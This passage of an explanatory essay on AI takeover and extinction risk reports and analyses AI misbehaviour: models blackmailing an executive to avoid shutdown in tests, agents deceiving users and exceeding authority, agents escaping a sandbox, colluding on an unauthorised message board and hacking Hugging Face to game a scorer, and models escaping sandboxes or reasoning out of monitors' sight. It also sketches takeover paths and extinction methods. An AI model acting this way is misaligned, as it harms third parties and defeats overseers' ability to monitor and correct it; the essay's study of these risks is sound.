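In another 2025 study, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to email at fictional companies and let them act on their own. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. In the version Anthropic used to compare models, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints Anthropic's statement that models that would normally refuse harmful requests also sometimes helped with corporate espionage. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

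The scenario was contrived, in that it gave the model a damaging secret just when it needed leverage, and few other ways to stop the shutdown. A model might have concluded that it was in a story where blackmail was the expected next step. To check, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test. If it blackmailed only because it recognised the scenario as fiction, we would expect the higher rate in the runs it called a test. However, the researchers couldn't assign the model's beliefs at random, and whatever made it call the situation real in some runs might also have made blackmail more likely.

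A model can also believe a scene is real and still play a part in it. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often under another name in one experiment, which suggests that something like this happens. Playing a part would make little difference to the victim, but a model that behaves badly only in certain roles is less likely to pursue one harmful plan across many situations.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives little weight to staged demonstrations like these. They can also make a model look safer than it is, if it behaves well because it has recognised the test. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it warned that this might have made the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment less reliable. The assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions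 was very low, partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

### Misbehaviour during ordinary tasks

Misbehaviour during ordinary work is harder to dismiss as play-acting, because the work isn't designed to tempt the model. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR took 18 cases from its own tests of ability and 24 from public documents, mostly about real use. Companies supplied the other two anonymously.

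In 25 of the cases, the agent both exceeded its authority and tried to conceal something. In five, it took steps that might have fooled even a user who looked closely. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

These counts can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and listed only the most interesting. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. That may be more because Anthropic is open about its models than because of how they behave. The counts also leave out any case that a company missed or didn't disclose.

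METR collected the incidents for a study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The main concern in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

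The four companies gave METR unusual access, but the terms favoured the companies. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and METR admits it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its main conclusions.

METR found that agents working on hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. By mid-2026 there was therefore good evidence of misaligned behaviour in real use, but not of the kind of ambition described in the power-seeking account.

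### The Hugging Face incident

A much more serious incident occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer, working in a sandbox that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that agents reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained a limited amount of private data there and also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

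A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release accounted for most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes an inquiry by METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research.

The incident began with tasks that the agents couldn't do. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. On 8 July, an agent set up an unauthorised message board after judging that it couldn't solve its task honestly. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used such a board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

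The agents already had a way to get the answers within four hours. But some had read a paper about the exercises, and they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the agents spent days hacking without improving their scores.

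Some of this resembles what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The agents had a modest aim, but they sought access and credentials because these might help them achieve it. OpenAI found that some stopped working on their own tasks and pursued whatever might be useful to the group. Others carried on after writing that the attack was arguably unauthorised. Unlike in the blackmail tests, nobody had written a story to tempt the agents, and the victim was real.

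But the agents were pursuing a test score, not lasting control over people, and their situation encouraged hacking. OpenAI had asked them to break into software, reduced its usual safeguards and given them no acceptable way to abandon an impossible task. They tried to make their cheating look legitimate, but Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

Some agents ended their own runs so that the others could learn from the result. This is hard to reconcile with a general drive to survive, but it fits Bostrom's point that an AI might let one copy stop if others would continue its work.

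The escape is also weaker evidence of extraordinary ability than it may seem. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that this one was not truly sealed off. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of sandboxes before.

Greenblatt and the other investigators read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and took no payment from OpenAI. But they covered only 7 to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the damage.

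### Other break-ins during tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. In each, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test to the open internet. These cases are weak evidence of bad goals, because a model with false information about where it is may attack a real company by mistake.

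A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, is harder to explain in this way. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (about 21%), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. As in OpenAI's test, the model was asked to hack something and ran without its usual cyber safeguards, so the rate is weak evidence of how often it would exceed its authority when answering a customer's email.

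Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe as its original four. A first scan found possible signs of internet access or other reasons for closer review in only 9.2 million of them. Most of the agents may never have had an opportunity to break into anything, so the search does not show that the risk is four in 481 million.

### Do harmful habits spread among AI agents?

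The Hugging Face incident also bears on the selection account, because methods and aims spread quickly from agent to agent. More than fifty agents had posted on the message board within a few hours of the first message. When one agent later found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours. OpenAI lists agents adopting one another's goals as one cause of the incident. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

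Ideas on the board roughly met Lewontin's conditions, since they varied, agents passed them on, and some spread much further than others. But an idea could spread even if it didn't work. The false belief about the scorer led agents to join the attack without raising anyone's score. The episode was very short by evolutionary standards. Most of the agents also ran on the same model, so it shows imitation among near-identical copies more than competition between different systems.

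OpenAI found that complex cheating had already become gradually more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training then reinforced it. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. In early July, OpenAI's engineers happened to erase an earlier message board while repairing damage agents had caused, but agents had built a new one by 8 July. Erasing the board deleted the agents' messages but did not change whatever in the model's weights had led them to build one.

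This training run is closer to Lo and Zhao's model of an evaluator with the wrong target than to a market. The training procedure favoured behaviour that scored well, some of that behaviour was harmful, and the developer noticed too late. The run is direct evidence that selection by score can strengthen a harmful trait in a leading AI model, but not that customers would choose such a model over an honest one.

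*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes controlled experiments that looked for this kind of drift in two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both began with some alignment training, but it gave only fragile protection. Individual agents came to break the rules more often when doing so repeatedly earned higher rewards, and agents in groups imitated others whose violations had succeeded. However, the researchers had designed environments in which violations could earn higher rewards, much as Pilgrim and colleagues designed a market that rewarded short answers. Such experiments show how agents respond to bad incentives, but not how often agents will face those incentives in the real world.

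The most dangerous version of the selection account, an open ecosystem, would require AI systems that copy themselves. Models have done this in tests, but copying alone is not enough for evolution. The copies would also have to meet Lewontin's conditions over many generations and run on computers that nobody shut down. METR's findings on rogue deployments suggest that agents in early 2026 could not have kept access to such computers against determined opposition.

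### Is oversight keeping up?

METR's findings in early 2026 were reassuring partly because, according to METR, the companies' most capable models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. People or other programs could therefore read the models' plans.

By December, this protection was weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are deteriorating. Some are deteriorating faster than expected, according to the technical paper behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The table gives two of AISI's results, as reported by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

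| Test | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problems solved without written working, by the time a strong competition student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to leave the weakest simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alert | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2), 32% (a model code-named DERWENT) |

AISI told the models to try to escape, so the second row does not show that they would try without being told to. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. The 45% figure applies only to the other runs, so only about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor could see the model's actions but not its reasoning, yet it still caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. AISI also found that models sometimes behaved differently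 when they were monitored.

Developers have to judge the danger from incomplete evidence like this. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally was very unlikely. It based this partly on its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment, but acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

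METR's reviewers were less satisfied. Their best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

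### What can current systems tell us about a superintelligence?

The agents in July did real damage while pursuing a narrow target, the kind Boudry says AI systems have. This makes it more plausible that a superintelligence could be dangerous without lasting drives, but we can't infer from it how likely developers are to build a dangerous one after correcting the training that contributed to the incident.

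No test has shown what an AI would do if it could take control of the world. None of the agents had that option, so we learn little from their not trying. Some agents exceeded their authority to improve a test score, but they might still have stopped well short of harming people on purpose. Agents that behaved well might have done so only because misbehaviour had no chance of succeeding.

Good behaviour in tests will become harder to interpret if models get better at recognising when they are being tested, but bad behaviour would still be useful evidence if researchers could rule out confusion and role-play.

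Trends across several generations of models are more informative than a single rate, but they may not continue. Anthropic says one limitation of its assessment is that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models are scaled up. Jurkovic and colleagues judge current risk to be low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, so their judgement can't be extended to a superintelligence.

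The evidence about selection is limited in a different way, because people still controlled the computers in all these experiments and incidents. OpenAI was able to stop the test runs and quarantine the model's weights. Nobody has observed capable AI systems competing for many generations without human control, and nobody could safely arrange such a test outside a closed simulation.

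## Could AI systems take control from humanity?

Both accounts require AI systems to gain control that people cannot take back. This could happen in two main ways. In a takeover, one AI or a coalition of AIs plans to seize control and succeeds. In gradual displacement, companies and governments hand one decision after another to AI systems because those that refuse lose to rivals, until people can no longer reverse the process.

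Writers usually associate power-seeking with takeover and natural selection with gradual displacement, but each could lead to either outcome. An AI with unintended goals might wait while people gave it more responsibility, and selfish systems that had spread through the economy might later seize whatever people tried to keep.

### What a takeover would require

An AI in a data centre can't arrest anyone or guard a building, so to take over, it would have to gain lasting control of computers, money, weapons and the people who operate them before anyone could stop it.

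An AI system's main advantages would be speed, copying and coordination. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer runs 100,000 copies of a system that works at five times human speed. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, but a copy can work all 8,760, so each copy does the work of about 22 people, and together they do the work of about 2.2 million. The copies could also share discoveries almost immediately, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. But identical copies have the same blind spots, so they could all miss an obvious flaw in a plan.

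The AI would also need someone or something to keep its computers running. At first it could pay, deceive or blackmail people to get this done. But as long as it depended on them, people would have some chance of taking back control. Automated power stations and chip factories would therefore matter more for keeping control than for seizing it.

Finally, people would have to miss the warning signs or respond badly. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks this is likely if AI improves very quickly. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says that risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for people to notice when things start to go wrong. He adds that even if a company noticed and delayed releasing its system, the world might not be safe, because security at leading AI companies is weak enough that someone could steal the system, or the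 methods for building it, and continue the work.

### Hendrycks's story of delegation

Hendrycks describes gradual displacement in a story he calls speculative and far from certain. It begins with AI agents becoming cheaper and more capable. Companies use them for administration, communications and software development, and give each agent its own goals and side-constraints.

People check the agents' work carefully at first, but checking costs money, so they stop after months or years in which nothing needs correcting. Each company's choice is reasonable, although people can learn little from a good record about rare failures or about how an agent will behave when it has more power.

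The tasks then become less specific. After an AI has spent a year producing advertisements from detailed instructions, for example, the company may find it more efficient to ask it for a whole new campaign based on what worked before. To do this, the AI needs more authority, so the company lets it use bank accounts, direct other AI systems, and hire and fire staff. Eventually AI systems make strategic decisions that chief executives and politicians make today. Companies and countries that limit AI's authority fall behind their competitors.

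By this stage, some systems have become very hard to remove. They may run power grids or financial systems, or play a large part in users' personal lives. Some persuade their overseers that an accessible off switch makes the system less reliable. Others appeal to human compassion, and governments may grant them a right not to be deactivated. Hendrycks attributes much of this to deliberate manipulation, but it could also happen without manipulation. A company might remove an off switch because an employee once pressed it by mistake and caused an expensive outage.

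In the last stage, AI systems are in charge of developing new ones. They could modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and Hendrycks expects the least constrained ones to improve fastest and drift furthest from what their designers intended. People would then have little influence over later generations of AI.

The early stages are easy to believe because they consist of ordinary business decisions. It is harder to explain why nobody could reverse those decisions. A company that lets an AI use its bank account can normally withdraw permission the next day. It can't do so only if it no longer has staff who can do the work, or if its rivals would ruin it while it trained new staff.

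### How reversible decisions could become irreversible

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and the systems cannot function without human work. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

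In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output pays for labour. To make money, a company therefore usually has to employ people, sell to them, or both. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their wages and much of their influence as customers. Strikes would achieve little, because employers could replace the strikers with software. A government that got most of its revenue by taxing AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

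People could try to protect their economic position through politics, but companies that profited from replacing workers would spend some of their gains to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to invest less in skills that AI will soon have. This would make replacing workers harder to undo, because fewer people would be able to do the work.

Many people might not object, because they could be getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose people direct 95% of the economy and AI systems direct the other 5%. If the human part grows by 2% a year and the AI part by 20%, after 30 years people will have about 80% more wealth but will direct only about 13% of the economy.

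Gradual displacement requires AI to do most of the work that people do, including physical work, at a lower cost. Those who keep people in charge must also lose out to competitors who don't, and collective efforts to change the rules must fail. It doesn't require a secret plan, or AI systems that coordinate or share a goal.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that last requirement will be met in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe. Jedlička objects that their feedback loops only make things worse, whereas real societies also produce negative feedback, as people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. The paper borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Serious conflict over AI might therefore begin long before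 AI systems were in control, simply because people expected them to take control.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss whether people would notice and coordinate. They show that resistance would be difficult, but Jedlička is right that they haven't shown it would fail. But resistance would have to work in many places at once. A country that kept people in charge of its companies and army could fall behind a rival that did not, so it would need either an agreement with the rival or enough strength to bear the disadvantage. Conflict could also speed up the handover if governments responded by rushing to build military AI.

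### Would rival AI systems restrain one another?

If many AI systems have different goals, each has a reason to stop any other from taking over. An AI that tried to seize control would have to defeat its rivals as well as humanity. People could also use some systems to watch the others.

This works less well if the systems are near-copies, like most of the agents that helped one another cheat in the Hugging Face incident. Models from different companies might have more reason to expose each other, though similar training could teach them similar habits.

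Even rival AI systems might prefer a deal to a fight. Suppose two AI systems each control 45% of the world's military power and people control 10%. Neither system has a majority alone, so each has a reason to seek human support, which gives people influence far beyond their 10% share. But the two systems could divide everything between themselves and avoid a damaging war. People's safety would then depend on whether the systems could trust each other to keep the deal. If one system's share grew to 55%, human support would no longer decide the outcome.

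Rivalry gives even less protection against gradual displacement, because competition drives that displacement. Two companies whose AI systems keep each other in check still face pressure to remove slow human approvals. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control this way without AI systems coordinating to seek power. Diversity among AI systems is a good reason to doubt that a single system will conquer the world, but it doesn't show that people will remain in charge.

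### People own the hardware and write the laws

People can cut the power to a data centre, and OpenAI did stop its test runs in July. But to shut down an AI, people need to know where it is running and be willing to accept the consequences. They might not be able to find copies on stolen or rented computers. The consequences also become harder to accept as hospitals, banks and power grids come to depend on AI, and a government that switched everything off might not survive the following month.

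Laws have similar limits. AI systems ordinarily cannot own property, but a person or company could hold it for them and follow their instructions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some systems might effectively own themselves. Judges, police and ministers might also rely on AI for most of what they know about the systems they are supposed to regulate. None of this is inevitable, and governments could forbid much of it now, while they still have the advantage.

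Owners could have a selfish reason to keep control of AI even if nobody cared about humanity, because shareholders stand to lose money if their company's AI stops serving their interests. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI will work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for humans to oversee it closely, and that owners who insist on close oversight will lose to those who don't. Owners could still dismiss an AI that performed badly. But if the only competitive replacement were another AI, the threat of dismissal would constrain individual systems without returning decisions to people.

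Many shareholders know little about the companies they own but still receive dividends. Owners of AI companies could be in a similar position if their systems reliably served their interests, so this defence depends on alignment. It might also protect only the owners. If a few people controlled everything through obedient AI systems, that would be terrible for most of humanity, but AI would not have taken control.

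### Physical and economic limits

A superintelligence would still need factories, energy and experiments. It might design a better chip in an afternoon, but building the factory to make it could take years. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, by 张, reports a discussion in which Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said this kind of gap between design and the physical world would be the most likely reason for no superintelligence explosion by 2036. He suggested that AI might excel on every benchmark but still fail to work outside simulation.

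Robots are far from being able to run an economy. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple tasks like folding laundry at roughly human speed. Running a chip factory without people is far harder. As long as some essential tasks required human hands or judgement, the people who did them could demand high pay or refuse to cooperate.

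These limits would delay a loss of control more than they would prevent it. An AI that took over could use human workers until it had enough robots. In gradual displacement, companies would build the robots and power stations because they expected to profit. Delay would still give people time to detect problems and agree on rules.

### How fast are capabilities growing?

METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model is expected to complete half the time. Task length is how long a human expert takes. In METR's original measurements, time horizons doubled every four months. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment and colleagues have since added much longer tasks, and Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

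METR compares models with skilled people who are new to a project, on self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can do everything an employee does in eight hours. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% for each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

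The overall trend holds up well when others reanalyse the data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a plausible systematic error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too high or too low. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early gains less impressive, but the best models have long since passed 30 minutes.

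The larger doubt is whether METR's results carry over to everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of those results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For 1 September, the extrapolation gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That was 133 times the central estimate from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one from Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of both.

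Deceiving investigators or winning over officials is probably more like messy office work than a self-contained programming task, so Naam's figures are a reason to doubt that a takeover is imminent. But models are also improving at work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing AI evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

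AI could progress much faster if it automated AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimated acceleration falls from about 2 times to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

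How far this could go depends on whether better AI speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. Suppose the first doubling of AI's efficiency takes 12 months, and each doubling makes research twice as fast.

| Work needed for each new doubling | Months taken by the first four doublings |
|---|---|
| The same as for the last | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
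| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 |

Only the first row describes an explosion. METR's findings suggest that AI is already speeding up research, but they don't show which row is closest to the truth, because they provide little evidence about how quickly the problems are getting harder.

This is the main disagreement between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He gives a probability above 50% to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Erdil gives this around 20%, because he doubts that AI systems with a fixed supply of computing power and roughly fixed data could keep improving themselves by many orders of magnitude. His median date for full automation is 2040.

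Takeover is much more plausible if Kokotajlo's faster timeline is right, because a system could go from manageable to overwhelming before companies improved their security or governments passed a law. Erdil's slower timeline would give people years to respond, but AI could still displace humans gradually, without an intelligence explosion, if companies and governments used those years to hand over decisions to it.

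## Why would AI control lead to extinction and not to survival under it?

AI systems that controlled the world's factories, power stations and armies might be able to kill everyone, but it doesn't follow that they would. Many presentations of the two accounts, including those of Hendrycks and Carlsmith, argue mainly that humans could lose control. Surveys can blur the difference between losing control and dying out. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites one in which AI researchers put the chance that losing control of AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at about 19% on average. That figure doesn't show how many of them expected everyone to die.

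### How people might die

An AI might kill people because they could still threaten it. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching them forever. Christiano replied that a very powerful AI could make people almost harmless using less than a trillionth of its resources. The motive is therefore strongest while an AI's control is new or incomplete. It belongs mainly to the power-seeking account, since it requires an AI that plans ahead to protect its position.

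People could also die in the fighting over control. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to kill a larger share of humanity, because it would find it harder to win in other ways. Failed takeover attempts could kill many people too. But an AI that still needed human allies would have a reason to keep them alive. Either misaligned goals or natural selection could lead to war, and competition adds the danger of war between AIs. Christiano thinks war between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die out after a takeover, because an AI fighting an equal might lose if it slowed down or left resources unused for our sake.

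A third possibility is that AI systems would have other uses for the resources people need to live. Yudkowsky famously wrote that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else", though land, plants and sunlight would be far more useful to an AI than human bodies. Soares recalls, but has not rechecked, that burning the living matter on a square metre of Earth yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there. The Sun could also supply raw material for computers. *On eating the sun* points out that it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. Earth would freeze if an AI took the Sun apart or enclosed it in a shell of solar collectors, called a Dyson sphere.

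Industry could also make Earth uninhabitable as a side effect. People now use about 20 trillion watts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat, while about 174,000 trillion watts of sunlight reach the planet. If machines doubled that power use every year, the waste heat would roughly equal the sunlight after about 13 years, and Earth would be too hot for people well before then. Christiano considers damage to the climate from rapid industrial growth much more plausible than a Dyson sphere. Overheating and the loss of resources could each happen under either account. An AI might build the factories to pursue its own goal, or competing systems might build them because slower-growing systems fell behind.

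Under the selection account, humans could also die out more slowly, without any attack. Suppose a field feeds ten people who can pay $10,000 a year for the food, and an AI-run company offers $100,000 a year to cover the field with solar panels. The owner will probably accept. If this happened everywhere, people without property would starve. But landowners could refuse such offers or live on the rent, so outbidding alone would not kill everyone. For that, AI systems would also have to take the remaining property or ruin the land around it.

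### Could an AI kill everyone?

In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether an AI could wipe out humanity if it tried. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so adaptable, numerous and dispersed. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

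The team first considered nuclear war. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the world's farmland.

Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find and kill communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk or rule it out.

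The third method was to heat the planet. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could make all of Earth uninhabitable. The researchers called this a true extinction threat, though they were unsure how AI would help bring it about.

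Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the necessary physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintained it had died

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The AI could also combine methods, for example by aiming nuclear weapons at the survivors of a pandemic.

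The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI could take control first and kill people later. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that won a similar surrender could then kill people by any method and take as long as it liked. This is a good objection because much of the difficulty in RAND's scenarios comes from keeping the plan secret and reaching the last survivors, and both would be easier for an AI that was already in control.

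The researchers also concluded that extinction would be plausible in their three scenarios only if someone intended it. This doesn't rule out accidental extinction by other means, such as the waste heat of a machine economy thousands of times larger than ours. They also did not study every deliberate method. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) mentions a cyberattack that cripples humanity's infrastructure, though people who already live without electricity would have a good chance of surviving one.

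### Would it cost much to spare people?

Some supporters of rapid AI development argue that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. Earth does receive very little of the Sun's light. It blocks a disc of area π*r*², where *r* is its radius, and at Earth's distance *d* the light has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². The fraction that Earth intercepts is therefore

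*r*² / 4*d*².

With a radius of 6,400 kilometres and a distance of 150 million kilometres, this comes to about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that needing few resources to spare Earth doesn't give an AI a reason to do it. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and he won't send you $77 merely because he can afford it. If an AI did care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because eight billion human bodies run on about 800 billion watts. That is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, though growing their food takes much more.

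For an AI that wanted to expand into space, the main drawback of protecting people might be delay. Greenblatt estimates that keeping them alive would probably slow its industry by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Distant galaxies drift out of reach over billions of years, so the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. It would give up even less by keeping people in shelters while industry destroyed the rest of the biosphere than by preserving Earth.

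Competition could make the same delay a serious disadvantage. Suppose two AI systems each double their industry every month, and one of them waits a month to protect people. Its industry will then remain half the size of its rival's, even though the delay hardly affects their eventual combined gains. An AI that would have spared people without rivals might therefore sacrifice them in a race. Competing systems could avoid this by agreeing to share the burden of protecting people, if they could trust one another to keep the agreement.

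### Would an AI care enough to pay?

If an AI could spare people using almost none of its resources, even a very weak preference could determine whether they live. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend more than that on things they barely care about, such as respecting gods they don't believe in. He finds it hard to be confident that an AI would have no feelings at all about the civilisation that created it, but a slight dislike of people could equally lead it to kill them.

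In *Transcript*, a question-and-answer session for the podcast *Bankless*, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI that cared about people even a tiny amount would let them survive. But he thinks giving an AI a tiny amount of care is as hard as making it care completely, just as a computer that behaved like Windows 11 only occasionally would still need all of the Windows 11 software. His argument would be right if developers had to specify exactly what the AI should care about. It is less convincing if AI systems pick up some concern for people from human writing and from training, as the experiments on Claude suggest they might, though not reliably.

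Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI that cared slightly about people would treat them as they want to be treated. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they suggest that an AI might preserve people but edit them to suit its other preferences, much as someone who loves nature might still remove its most painful parasites. Or it might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. Most of their examples describe miserable or distorted lives, so they give more reason to doubt a good future than to doubt survival.

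Even a tiny share of the universe may be a large amount. One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 unit and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Whether this AI would slow its expansion to spare people, as the reader expects, depends on how many stars it would lose by waiting. Eight billion deaths would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars. Suppose it could reach a billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each. If waiting put even a trillionth of those stars out of reach, it would lose 100 million stars, so it would let people die. It might spare them if each extra star mattered less to it than the last, as extra money does to most people.

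Greenblatt suggests that an AI could keep people alive because aliens it later met would reward it for doing so. Soares accepts that an AI might save records of human brains to sell. Nobody knows whether anyone exists who would offer such a reward or buy the records.

### Would trade or bargaining keep the peace?

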